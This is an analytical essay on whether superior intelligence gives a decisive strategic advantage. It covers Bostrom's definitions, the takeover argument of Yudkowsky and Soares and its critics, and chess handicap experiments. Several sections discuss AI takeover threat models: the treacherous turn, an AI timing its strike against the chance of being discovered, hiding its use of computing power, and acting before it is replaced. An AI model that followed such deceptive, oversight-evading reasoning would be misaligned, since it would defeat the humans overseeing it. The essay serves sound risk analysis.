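# Does superior intelligence bring decisive power over opponents who resist?

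## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than any human would gain such a lead. Writers on AI risk have argued about this ever since. Much of the argument depends on a more general question: when one side in a conflict thinks much better than the other, how often does it win, and how completely?

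How completely one side wins matters as much as how often it wins. Someone can believe that a superintelligent machine would beat any human strategist most of the time and still doubt that it would rule anyone.

### Bostrom's definition and the singleton

Bostrom's fifth chapter defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The phrase "and other" covers money, allies, territory and secrecy, so the advantage need not consist of intelligence or come from it. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a state that could take over the world but chooses not to do so still has the advantage.

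Other writers define the term slightly differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum speak of an actor who can use AI to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe overwhelming military and economic dominance, and add that the leader could neutralise its opponents' defences with little loss or risk. Bostrom's definition sets no limit on losses, so it might include a state that could conquer everyone else only by losing its own largest cities, which the 2025 definition would exclude.

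A companion idea is the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

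A decisive strategic advantage is a capability, while a singleton is an outcome. The holder of such an advantage may never form a singleton, and a singleton can grow out of treaties or converging values without anyone dominating anyone else. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, but this long-run forecast gives little support to the narrower claim that the first builder of a superintelligence will form one by force. Whether an advantage leads to a singleton depends on how the leader uses it. Bostrom suggests in his note that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up.

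### A stricter reading

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, the computational biologist and AI researcher Koichi Takahashi (2023) defines the advantage as having "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". This is more exact than Bostrom's "sufficient for domination". Under Bostrom's wording, a holder might succeed because its rivals panic, quarrel or surrender early. Takahashi's definition rules that out, since the holder must be able to counter the best resistance anyone could offer.

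Even this version has a problem, because a countermeasure is useful only if it comes in time. In rock-paper-scissors, every move has an effective countermeasure, yet no player has a decisive advantage, because both must move before seeing what the other does. Takahashi's analysis allows for this. In his account, a dominant agent has to predict its opponents further ahead than both the time they need to react and the delays in its own communications. He adds that it would also have to predict disturbances from the environment, which no opponent controls.

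Almost no actor in history would meet Takahashi's standard, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify that one had. Bostrom's looser wording is easier to test against evidence, but it leaves open how much an advantage can depend on luck and the victims' cooperation and still count as "sufficient".

### Relative to the era and to the opponents

Whether a given level of technology or intelligence confers a decisive strategic advantage depends on what opponents are capable of. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. For example, a modern armoured brigade with fuel and spare parts would have devastated any medieval kingdom, but dozens of states could fight it today.

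The same holds between rivals at a single date. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI systems at numbered capability levels. Proponents of a race to build AI tend to picture some level N that beats everyone below it, including a rival at level N − 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that the advantage depends on distance, so that a system at level 30 dominates rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. If they are right, we can't say whether a superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage without specifying what the other side has. Facing the world of 2014 would be very different from facing thousands of slightly weaker systems.

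### Three grades of winning

People who say that the smarter side "wins" may mean that it wins more often than not, that it nearly always wins, or that it wins so completely that no rival can recover. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

A modest edge in each round makes overall victory nearly certain when there are many rounds and no single loss is fatal. A side with a 60% chance of winning each round, independent of the others, will win most of 101 rounds about 98% of the time. But if one defeat is fatal, a side with a 99% chance of winning each round survives 100 rounds only about 37% of the time. Slow commercial competition looks more like the first contest, and a covert seizure of power more like the second, because one exposed step would unite everyone against the plotter. Even a very large edge in each round may not be enough for such a seizure to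 succeed.

Winning beyond recovery differs from winning a war because the loser can never fight again. Germany lost the First World War outright and was fighting most of the same powers again two decades later. The EA Forum entry suggests that dominating opponents may be much harder than destroying them or threatening to, and may require a position that no existing or future attack could break. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, adds that a leader's advantage must last long enough for the leader to use it, while rivals only have to build something that blocks the takeover, which usually takes less time than building the means to take over.

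The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 shows how much the grades can differ. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, one participant proposed the Manhattan Project as the standard example of a decisive advantage, arguing that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its few weapons, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. He thought a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it and might have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. Neither view can be tested, but the reply is strong enough to make the monopoly a poor example of winning beyond recovery, even if one thinks the United States would have come out ahead in the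 war.

### A state with an AI, or an AI on its own account

The holder of the advantage could be a state or company that uses AI, or an AI system acting for itself. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines based partly on this distinction. The dominance doctrine predicts that the first actor to build a superintelligence will keep control of it and overwhelm all others. The extinction doctrine largely agrees about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but predicts that the builders will lose control and the superintelligence will prevail. Both predictions therefore hold only if superior intelligence brings decisive power. A third view, the replacement doctrine, predicts that AI will take over much human work without giving any one actor the military technology to prevail over all others.

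A government seeking a decisive strategic advantage has an army, a tax base and territory before its AI does anything, but it also has the slow committees and rival factions of any human institution. An AI acting for itself may have no army, tax base or territory, and its makers are among its opponents. A company falls somewhere in between. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting in Katja Grace's reading group, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

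The advantage can also belong to a smaller group within a state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. But KatjaGrace had remarked of the nuclear case that even if the country could have dominated the world by bombing, any small group within the project would have found it hard to do so.

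Bostrom also argues that an AI would be more willing than a government to use the advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his reasoning that many of the things that hold humans back would not apply to a machine. For example, people are wary of betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine need not be. Wu accepts most of this but objects that an AI with several goals might settle on a plan that does not maximise its control over the world. This dispute is about how willing an AI would be to use an advantage, and does not settle whether intelligence would provide one.

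### Intelligence, returns and headroom

Intelligence here means the ability to choose actions that achieve goals. It is separate from speed and number of copies. A thousand copies of a middling planner are more like a large staff than a genius, and a planner with bad judgement still makes bad decisions when it runs faster.

Returns to intelligence are how much more an actor achieves for each further gain in intelligence. They diminish when each equal gain adds less than the one before. Takahashi argues that they usually diminish steeply, at least where the gain comes from computing power. If looking one step further into the future takes ten times as much computation, a rival with a thousand times your computing power sees three steps further than you, and a rival with a million times your computing power sees only six. He concludes that a slight lead in prediction is not enough, and that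 a reliable advantage over other agents would take orders of magnitude more computing power than they have.

That "many problems are like this" does not show that problems "generally" are. Where the work grows only with the square of the problem's size, four times the computing power handles a problem twice as large, which is far better than logarithmic returns. Better methods can also change how the work grows. So the shape of the returns has to be worked out case by case.

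Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful adult already plays it perfectly and a superintelligence could only draw against them. Multiplying hundred-digit numbers in one's head has a lot. Headroom limits how much performance can improve, and returns describe how quickly it improves as intelligence increases.

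### Four things that offset an edge: two firms and a contract

Critics of the claim that intelligence wins point mainly to resources, chance, missing information and adaptation by the opponent. An invented example can show all four. Two firms, Alder and Birch, submit sealed bids to rebuild a town's bridge, and the lower bid wins. Alder has much better planners. The job would cost Alder $10 million with ordinary planning. Extra analysis would save $400,000 in the first month, $100,000 in the second and $25,000 in the third, with each month's savings a quarter of the previous month's. However long Alder's planners continue, the total never passes about $533,000. If the best human planners would stop after two months, having saved $500,000, further planning could save at most about $33,000 more.

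**Resources.** Birch owns a quarry next to the site and can do the job for $9.2 million without any clever planning. Alder cannot get below roughly $9.47 million, so however well it plans, it cannot underbid Birch on this contract without taking a loss. Believers in the power of intelligence would answer that Alder might think of buying its own quarry, but that takes time, capital and a willing seller.

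Chance can let the less careful planner win. Suppose there is no quarry and the firms have equal costs. A hard frost, which has a one-in-five chance of coming, would add $300,000 to the job, so Alder sensibly adds $60,000 to its price. Birch forgets about frost, bids lower and wins, and the winter turns out mild. This carelessness would lose Birch a lot of money over many contracts, but the town is building only one bridge. Chance can also favour concentration of power. Takahashi notes that an actor who gains a temporary lead by luck might make it permanent before the others catch up.

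**Missing information.** Birch's order book is empty, and it has decided to bid at cost to keep its crews employed. Unlike the frost, this is already settled, and people in Birch's office know it. Alder's planners can improve their guess about the bid by studying Birch's published accounts. To be sure, they would need information from inside the office, and having that access is different from being intelligent.

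**Adaptation.** Suppose Alder wins after all, and more contracts follow. Birch studies the published winning bids, sees that Alder always charges cost plus 8%, and starts bidding just below that. It may also hire one of Alder's planners. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that when a system optimises alone among agents who adapt, its own actions change the conditions its plans relied on, and that greater scale is unlikely to fix this. Alder may still win, because it can adapt too, probably faster, but it can no longer win with a fixed plan. Birch, however, can adapt only if it is still in business when the second contract comes up, so adaptation protects far better against an opponent who wins often than against one whose first win is final.

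## The argument that superior intelligence wins, premise by premise

Bostrom asked whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and expect the machine itself to win, whoever builds it. Chapter 6, on a fight between humanity and a superintelligence, is titled "We'd Lose". They answer objections in an online supplement.

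Neither book sets out the argument as a list, but both rely on something close to these four premises:

1. In the skills that decide conflicts, there is a lot of headroom above human thinking.
2. A machine with that margin can turn it into technology, money and influence.
3. It can gather these before anyone acts against it.
4. Its opponents cannot unite or catch up in time.

If only the first two premises held, the machine would be something like a very successful company, rich and influential, but the police could still act against it. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. At 95% each, that rises to 81%. Two people who both find every premise plausible can therefore disagree widely about how likely the conclusion is.

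### How much better than humans could anything think?

Bostrom's case that intelligence can exceed the human level begins with hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. A computer can also fill a warehouse, since it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. These facts show that machines can be faster and larger than brains, but speed and size are not the same as better judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares point to human failings as evidence that judgement could be better. In the supplement's *Why would making humans smarter help?* they cite the saying that science advances one funeral at a time, because old scientists never change their minds, and they see no law of nature that requires this.

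Some tasks leave little room for improvement, as Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Forks may already be 95% as good as they can be, in which case even a brilliant designer could not make one twice as good. Weather forecasting also leaves little room, because weather is so complex that small errors soon ruin any forecast. Grace guesses that the skills that matter leave a lot of room for improvement, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

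In a 2026 essay republished by Asia Times, the economist Noah Smith grants that machines are now smarter than people in many respects and asks why daily life has changed so little. One possibility is that humans are already near the limit in some kinds of thinking. Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", because past a certain point further work makes little difference. He also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. For example, if the best possible forecaster would call 80% of close elections correctly and good human teams call 77%, even the most intelligent machine could improve on those teams by only three percentage points.

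But the fact that daily life looks unchanged is poor evidence about headroom, because it would look the same if headroom were vast and adoption were slow. Smith himself cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions.

A better reply from proponents is that winning a conflict differs from forecasting one. A general who cannot predict which road the enemy will take can block both. Small margins also matter more in contests than in solitary tasks. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes the writer Gwern's point that a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. Grace puts competitive tasks among those with a lot of headroom, since each improvement is worth something as long as the opponent keeps competing. But she adds that in a zero-sum contest the winner gets no more than the loser had to lose.

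So the first premise is well supported for speed, memory, calculation and much of engineering, but doubtful for predicting what people and governments will do. Games with dice or hidden cards provide direct evidence on this, because researchers can sometimes work out perfect play and measure how far humans fall short of it. Forecasting contests provide similar evidence for real events. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that machines would gain much in long-range strategy.

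### From better thinking to power

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would make a machine dangerous: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. A machine with some of these could use them to acquire the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize technology most. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, they write that inventing things gave humans one of their most important advantages over other species, and they expect much of an AI's power to come the same way. They admit that a scientist in 1850 would have had trouble guessing the next century's inventions. But in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they explain that they think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's machines would run close to the limits of physics than to predict what those machines would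 be.

Grace objects that people's power does not come from their own intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he has knowledge that millions of people worked out and passed on, and banks, phones and trade that let him cooperate with strangers. Large projects also depend on many people. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest mathematicians who ever lived. Grace sees no reason to expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to out-invent a hundred thousand people.

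This point is strong against a single machine slightly above human level, but much weaker against a large population of them. Data centres can run as many copies as their owners will pay for. Smith doubts that machines will ever far exceed us in raw intelligence, but still thinks that running many copies could alone amount to another industrial revolution. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing society's stored knowledge and at coordinating with each other.

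Some of that knowledge is hard to acquire. Smith describes the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump taller than a millimetre. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how the firm does it, because the skill consists of many small habits spread across many employees. An AI could perhaps learn these habits from cameras and sensors on the factory floor, but people would have to give it access. Grace similarly observes that people's power in general depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and recognise their rights. Humans may not do any of this for an AI, and if it does useful work, its owner gets the pay.

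Intelligence seems to bring only moderate success among humans. Grace cites very rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is not enough to give them power over others. Humans may be too alike for such comparisons to reveal much, but Grace counters that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and estimates the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800 points. Much of the gap between human players comes from practice, so it is an unreliable measure of how much their intelligence differs.

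In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that extreme power may correlate even less with a talent for abstract reasoning than with height. He also points out that if intelligence means whatever brings people power, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That definition would make the second premise true automatically, so testing the premise requires measuring intelligence some other way, such as by skill at games or research, and then looking at how much power it brings.

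Grace also separates two claims that are easily confused. The first is that whoever has more control today will tend to have an even larger share tomorrow. The second is that a cleverer party will overtake one that starts with more control. An AI that begins with nothing would need the second claim to be true, and the first works against it. The blogger titotal has tested the second claim using chess with missing pieces, which shows how much skill can make up for a poor start in a small and orderly world. Business and investing records show how much money better prediction earns, and tests of AI persuasion show how much influence it brings.

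### The wait for experiments

Most research also depends on things happening in the physical world, so thinking a thousand times faster need not bring inventions a thousand times sooner. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, in the supplement, illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so no car could bring the whole trip below that.

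Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but argue that a clever researcher would also try to shorten the slow part. Such a researcher might find the answer in old data, run many quick and unreliable tests side by side, or build a device that works whichever theory turns out to be right. They cite the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, because researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. But two years is a modest saving, and people had spent much of the earlier time developing those methods.

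General relativity is their better example. Einstein's theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so physicists had good reason to believe it before the eclipse photographs of 1919 confirmed that the sun bends starlight. In 1911 Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending, and by 1915 he had corrected this by further thought, without any eclipse measurements. But astronomers had spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit, and thought alone could not have supplied those measurements.

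People have examined the bottleneck most closely in AI research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times faster, giving 900 times as much mental labour. The interviews suggested that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back, although the extra labour could extract considerably more insight from each experiment. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* is more optimistic about substituting thought for computing power, and gives a good chance that the shortage would slow progress only late in the process.

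Software is a favourable case because the experiments run on computers. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the gain for physical technology. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* finds almost no work on questions such as how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of AIs working at human speed, or at a hundred times human speed. The second premise depends on the size of that gain, because if a thousandfold increase in thinking brings new weapons only twice as soon, rivals have years to respond.

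### What other animals show

Introductions to AI risk often begin by comparing humans with other species. The reasoning is that humans decide what happens to gorillas because humans are cleverer, so something cleverer than humans will decide what happens to us. Chapter 1 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "Humanity's Special Power".

The comparison proves that such dominance is possible, because a difference that began in brains has at least once left one species so powerful that no other large animal can resist it or catch up. But cleverer species do not always win. Elephants do not rule gnats, as Grace remarks, and many geologists think that the spread of land plants, which have no brains, helped cause the late Devonian extinctions some 370 million years ago.

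Human history complicates the comparison further. People with brains like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they lived in small bands and had little effect on the planet. Their population has grown from perhaps a few million at the end of the last ice age to over eight billion now. Their brains did not improve much in between, but their stock of knowledge grew, and so did the number of people adding to it and their ability to trade and organise. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Anthology Intelligence*, calls humanity's collective brain a superintelligence that already exists. If he is right, an AI's opponent is this collective rather than any one human.

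But culture cannot be the whole explanation, because only certain kinds of brain can accumulate it. Chimpanzees have had as much time as we have, and they still make much the same tools as they did long ago. Before they had farms or writing, people with stone weapons also seem to have helped wipe out many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas, though scientists dispute how much climate contributed.

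There may be a threshold of intelligence that humans have already crossed. Nintil suspects that the difference between humans and other animals is almost binary, since no group of lizards would build a civilisation no matter how much time it had. On this view, a machine smarter than humans would accumulate knowledge faster but would not make a second leap like the one from ape to human. Bostrom instead pictures a continuous scale, with the village idiot and Einstein close together and much more room above them both. Comparing humans with other animals cannot settle this, because Earth has only one species above the supposed threshold.

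Culture therefore supports both sides of the argument. It undermines the claim that a small gain in individual intelligence makes a species dominant, but it also means that an AI could start with most of the knowledge humans took 300,000 years to build up. The more important difference between the gorillas' position and ours may be that gorillas did not anticipate humans. They did not build the first humans, could not read human plans, and could not cut off the human food supply. At least at first, people can build an AI, read its plans, and cut off its electricity.

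### A version without exotic technology

Grace tests the argument by applying it to companies. A large corporation pursues goals that plainly differ from humanity's, and it can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, it ought to take over the world. Corporations do cause trouble, but humans keep them under some control. Grace argues that the argument therefore needs to include a reason why an AI would not stay within bounds when companies do.

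Nintil suggests that Google is less efficient than it might be because each employee can do only a few jobs well, nobody can remember all the code, everyone spends time in meetings, and some people quit, play politics or talk to the press. Nintil then imagines a "Google Borg" whose employees communicate telepathically, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster, so that a year's thought would take them less than four days. Nintil thinks this entity could threaten humanity's existence "if allowed enough time".

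Nintil's example deliberately excludes self-replicating nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and an ability to talk anyone into anything, which writers on AI risk often rely on. The machine makes no radical scientific discoveries, improves itself only a little, and persuades no better than the best human con artist. It has speed, memory and skill at planning. Nintil also assumes that someone has given it a hostile goal and that safety research has failed, so the example concerns what such a machine could do, not how likely one is to exist.

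Nintil accepts that intelligence has diminishing returns in an unpredictable world, and once took this as a reason to think AI would not be dangerous. Hitler rose partly through oratory, but a blunder or a better move by an opponent could have stopped him, and no speaker could have led Germany in the 1930s on a programme of making paperclips. Nintil also does not believe that a machine could start a civil war through a bizarre chain of small events that only it could foresee, but still worries about AI's speed and planning. Surroundings matter too, since a small data centre in the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, could do very little.

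This version needs only much weaker forms of the first two premises. Hardly anyone disputes that machines can be faster than people and remember more. Planning is the questionable part, since Takahashi's point about how much harder it gets to look further ahead applies to it. Without exotic weapons the machine also needs time, so the argument depends more on whether its opponents will give it any.

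### Who chooses when the conflict starts

Critics tend to picture an AI stealing some money or copying itself to another company's computers. Someone notices within weeks, and the AI then faces governments that have armies and control the electricity. Proponents think that an AI clever enough to win would also be clever enough not to act too early. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a machine with hostile aims behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour earns it trust and freedom, and strikes only once it expects to succeed.

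There may never be an open fight. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts the central story of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which a superintelligence releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The victims hand over power themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possible scenario, and it shows why they give little weight to lists of human military assets, since an army is of little use to people who don't know they have an enemy.

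But the longer an AI prepares in secret, the more likely it is to be discovered. Suppose that it would have a 30% chance of winning if it struck after one year and a 90% chance after three. If its makers have a 2% chance of discovering it each month, striking after one year succeeds about 24% of the time and waiting three years succeeds about 43% of the time, so it does better to wait. At a 10% monthly chance of discovery, the figures are 8% and 2%, so it does better to strike early but will probably lose either way. These numbers are invented, but they show that a hidden planner cannot simply wait until it is sure to win, and that even a superb planner's chances depend on how closely people are watching.

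Other events could force a patient AI to act early. Its makers might replace it with a newer model with different goals. Another AI, less patient or less capable, might try first and fail, and the alarm would bring closer scrutiny of every system, including the patient one. Governments could also start the conflict. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* finds it reasonable to expect that countries facing a rival's superintelligence would consider preventive action, including war, before the AI had done anything.

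Proponents can answer that a warning only helps if people act on it. A company that catches a profitable system misbehaving may patch the fault and keep running it. An AI that expects to be replaced might also act before it is certain of success, even at poor odds, because it has nothing to lose by trying. Such gambles would make failed attempts more common, though, and critics expect the warning from failed attempts to protect us.

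An AI's ability to hide also depends on where it can run. Nintil notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs about 350 gigabytes of memory, and expects far more capable systems to need much more. An escaped AI could not run on household computers, so if the big data centres were secure, defenders would know where to look. One reviewer of the essay objected that an AI might seize a large share of a data centre's computing power without the owners noticing. Another cited simulations in which training a large model across several cities was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower. Evidence about computer attacks by AI systems bears on both this premise and the second, as does the behaviour of nuclear-armed states, which have had strong reasons to strike a rival before it grew too strong.

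### Could the opponents unite or catch up?

Bostrom's main reason for the fourth premise is speed. If a system went from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, a rival project a few months behind would be unable to counter it. Such a rapid rise depends on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Grace replies that such loops can run at many different speeds. Technology already helps to improve technology, and the result so far has been growth over centuries. She also thinks the total amount of machine thinking matters. AI systems whose combined thinking slightly exceeded von Neumann's probably could not take over the world, while systems equal to a million modern civilisations probably could.

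Humans would also become more capable, so Grace argues that AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest software, including AI tools that pursue no goals of their own. An AI artist acting by itself would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022. Grace thinks a machine acting alone still has some advantages, because it may have abilities that nobody can build into a tool, every step is guided by the final goal, and no time is lost passing work back and forth. But she thinks the time saved matters mostly for quick, minor tasks. For example, being good at mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, but it matters less for a big financial decision, when anyone can use a calculator.

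Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the supplement's question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare trying to do so to building cyborg horses in 1908 to race the Model T. Such a horse might eventually be possible, but cars would reach the same speed long before then. Even if an implant let someone control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million, ten thousand times faster.

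This is convincing about brain implants, but it doesn't answer Grace's argument, in which people keep their ordinary brains and use tools that improve along with AI. A better reply is that human supervision causes delay. Suppose a machine needs one minute to prepare each decision and a person takes an hour to approve it. An unsupervised rival would make about sixty decisions in the time the supervised machine makes one. The delay might hardly matter in designing a weapon over five years, but it could be fatal in a battle or a computer attack, and the defenders would be under pressure to let their machines act without approval. If they did, their safety would depend on whether their own AIs were really on their side. Grace expects people to be wary of relying on systems whose aims they can't check, which slows the spread of dangerous machines but also slows the defence.

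Weaker opponents can sometimes unite against a leader without catching up with its technology. To do so, they have to recognise the threat in time and fear the leader more than they fear each other. The Spanish conquistadors' opponents did not meet these conditions, and some of them became allies of the Spanish. Armies in modern wars have usually known who the enemy was and have had time to adapt. Rivalry between nuclear-armed states is the hardest test for the fourth premise, because a state that is far behind and has no allies may still be able to destroy the leader's cities.

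## Chess with missing pieces

Chess players can test how far skill makes up for a starting disadvantage, because they can handicap the stronger player by a known amount and replay the contest as often as they like. The stronger player gives odds by starting without some pieces. In queen odds, the missing piece is the queen. Masters gave odds to weaker players long before computers, because an even game between a master and a beginner is dull for both.

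### Measuring the gap in skill

Elo ratings turn a difference in skill into an expected result. If one player is rated D points below another, the formula gives the lower-rated player an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Players with equal ratings expect 50% each. A player 200 points below the opponent expects 24%, and a player 400 points below expects 9%, or one point for every ten that the opponent scores. Each further 400 points makes that ratio ten times worse. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, an International Master needs a rating of about 2400 and a grandmaster about 2500, and no human has ever passed 2882.

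In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts his own rating at about 1100 and the chess engine Stockfish 14's at 3549. Under the Elo formula, that gap of 2,449 points means he should expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games (10^(2449/400) ≈ 1.3 million). He thinks his real chance is even lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. Nobody has played enough games to check the formula at rating gaps this large.

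The formula also gives a "performance rating" based on a player's results. Someone who scores 50% against opponents rated 2400 on average has a performance rating of 2400, and someone who scores 76% has one of about 2600. When an engine gives odds, its performance rating estimates the break-even rating, which is the rating a human would need to score half the points against it at those odds.

### An amateur against Stockfish

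titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it on the website Lichess at the strongest setting, with one second of calculation per move. At queen odds he won nine games out of ten, and lost the other by blundering away his own queen. He avoided obvious mistakes and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, he began with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

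titotal did much worse with smaller handicaps. He won about half his games when Stockfish lacked both bishops. When it lacked a rook, he lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, then played about 30 more before he won, which he counts as a 2% win rate. When it lacked only a knight, he lost every game. He thinks the missing rook helped him so little because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces.

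The samples are small. Nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate from about 56% to over 99%, and he describes only four games at two-bishop odds. But the main result does not depend on the exact rate, because a player whom the formula gives less than one chance in a million won most of his games once he had an extra queen.

titotal aimed this result at Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of such a fight hardly matter because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replies that the same reasoning would "prove" that Stockfish beats him without a queen. There is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, he concludes, and a less intelligent AI under human control might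 therefore defeat a much cleverer one that had escaped it.

He is right that intelligence does not beat every handicap, and one counterexample is enough to prove it. But Miles's side only needs to claim that intelligence beats the handicaps an AI would actually face, so it matters a great deal how large a handicap must be to offset greater intelligence.

How much an advantage in resources helps the weaker player depends partly on whether they can hold on to it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has given knight odds to many students. Kaufman, rated about 2400, would break even at those odds with a student rated about 1800, so the knight is worth some 600 points at that level. He thinks it is worth about 1,000 points against an International Master, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, because either child is likely to lose a piece by accident. When titotal was a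 child, his father could beat him at queen odds, but Stockfish cannot do so now.

One reader of titotal's post objected with an example from video games. Designers of strategy games often give the computer player extra resources at higher difficulty levels, and experienced humans still beat it reliably. In these games, the human is the cleverer side and wins with fewer resources against an opponent that uses its resources badly.

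### Why Stockfish was a weak test

Chess engines had a modest record in odds games before 2023. Komodo, one of the strongest, beat the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 after starting two pawns down, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. It did worse when giving a knight, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters, according to Marcogio9 (2024) in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. Joshi (2025) writes in *Search-contempt* that the best engines of the time could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds. That is more plausible for rook and queen odds than for knight odds, since an engine that scores a third of the points against grandmasters should easily beat 2000-rated players.

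Stockfish plays badly when it starts without its queen, for two reasons. Its developers test it on games that start roughly level, so they have not prepared it for such positions. It also looks for the move that does best against the best reply. This works in a level game, but an engine that starts a queen down loses against perfect replies whatever it plays, so it has little basis for choosing a move that would confuse a human.

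Suppose an engine that is a rook down can choose between two moves. The quiet move leads to a simple position, still a rook down, where a decent human player will win 95% of the time. The other move sets a trap. The correct reply wins at once, but it is hard to see, and the player will find it only 70% of the time. The trap is the worse move against a perfect opponent, because it loses faster, but it raises the engine's chances against this player from 5% to 30%.

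Leela Chess Zero is a free engine whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers changed it in several steps so that it would choose the trap.

The first step was a setting called contempt, introduced in July 2023 and described in *Leela Chess Zero's The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation (2023)*. Leela estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position, and contempt adjusts these estimates for a rating difference that the user enters. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, gives the example of setting the opponent's rating 400 points lower and using Leela to find openings that exploit the difference. The first public odds bot, which plays without a knight, came in November 2023. According to *Leela Chess Zero's Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess (2023)*, its settings were for a 3300-rated engine playing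 a 2800-rated human.

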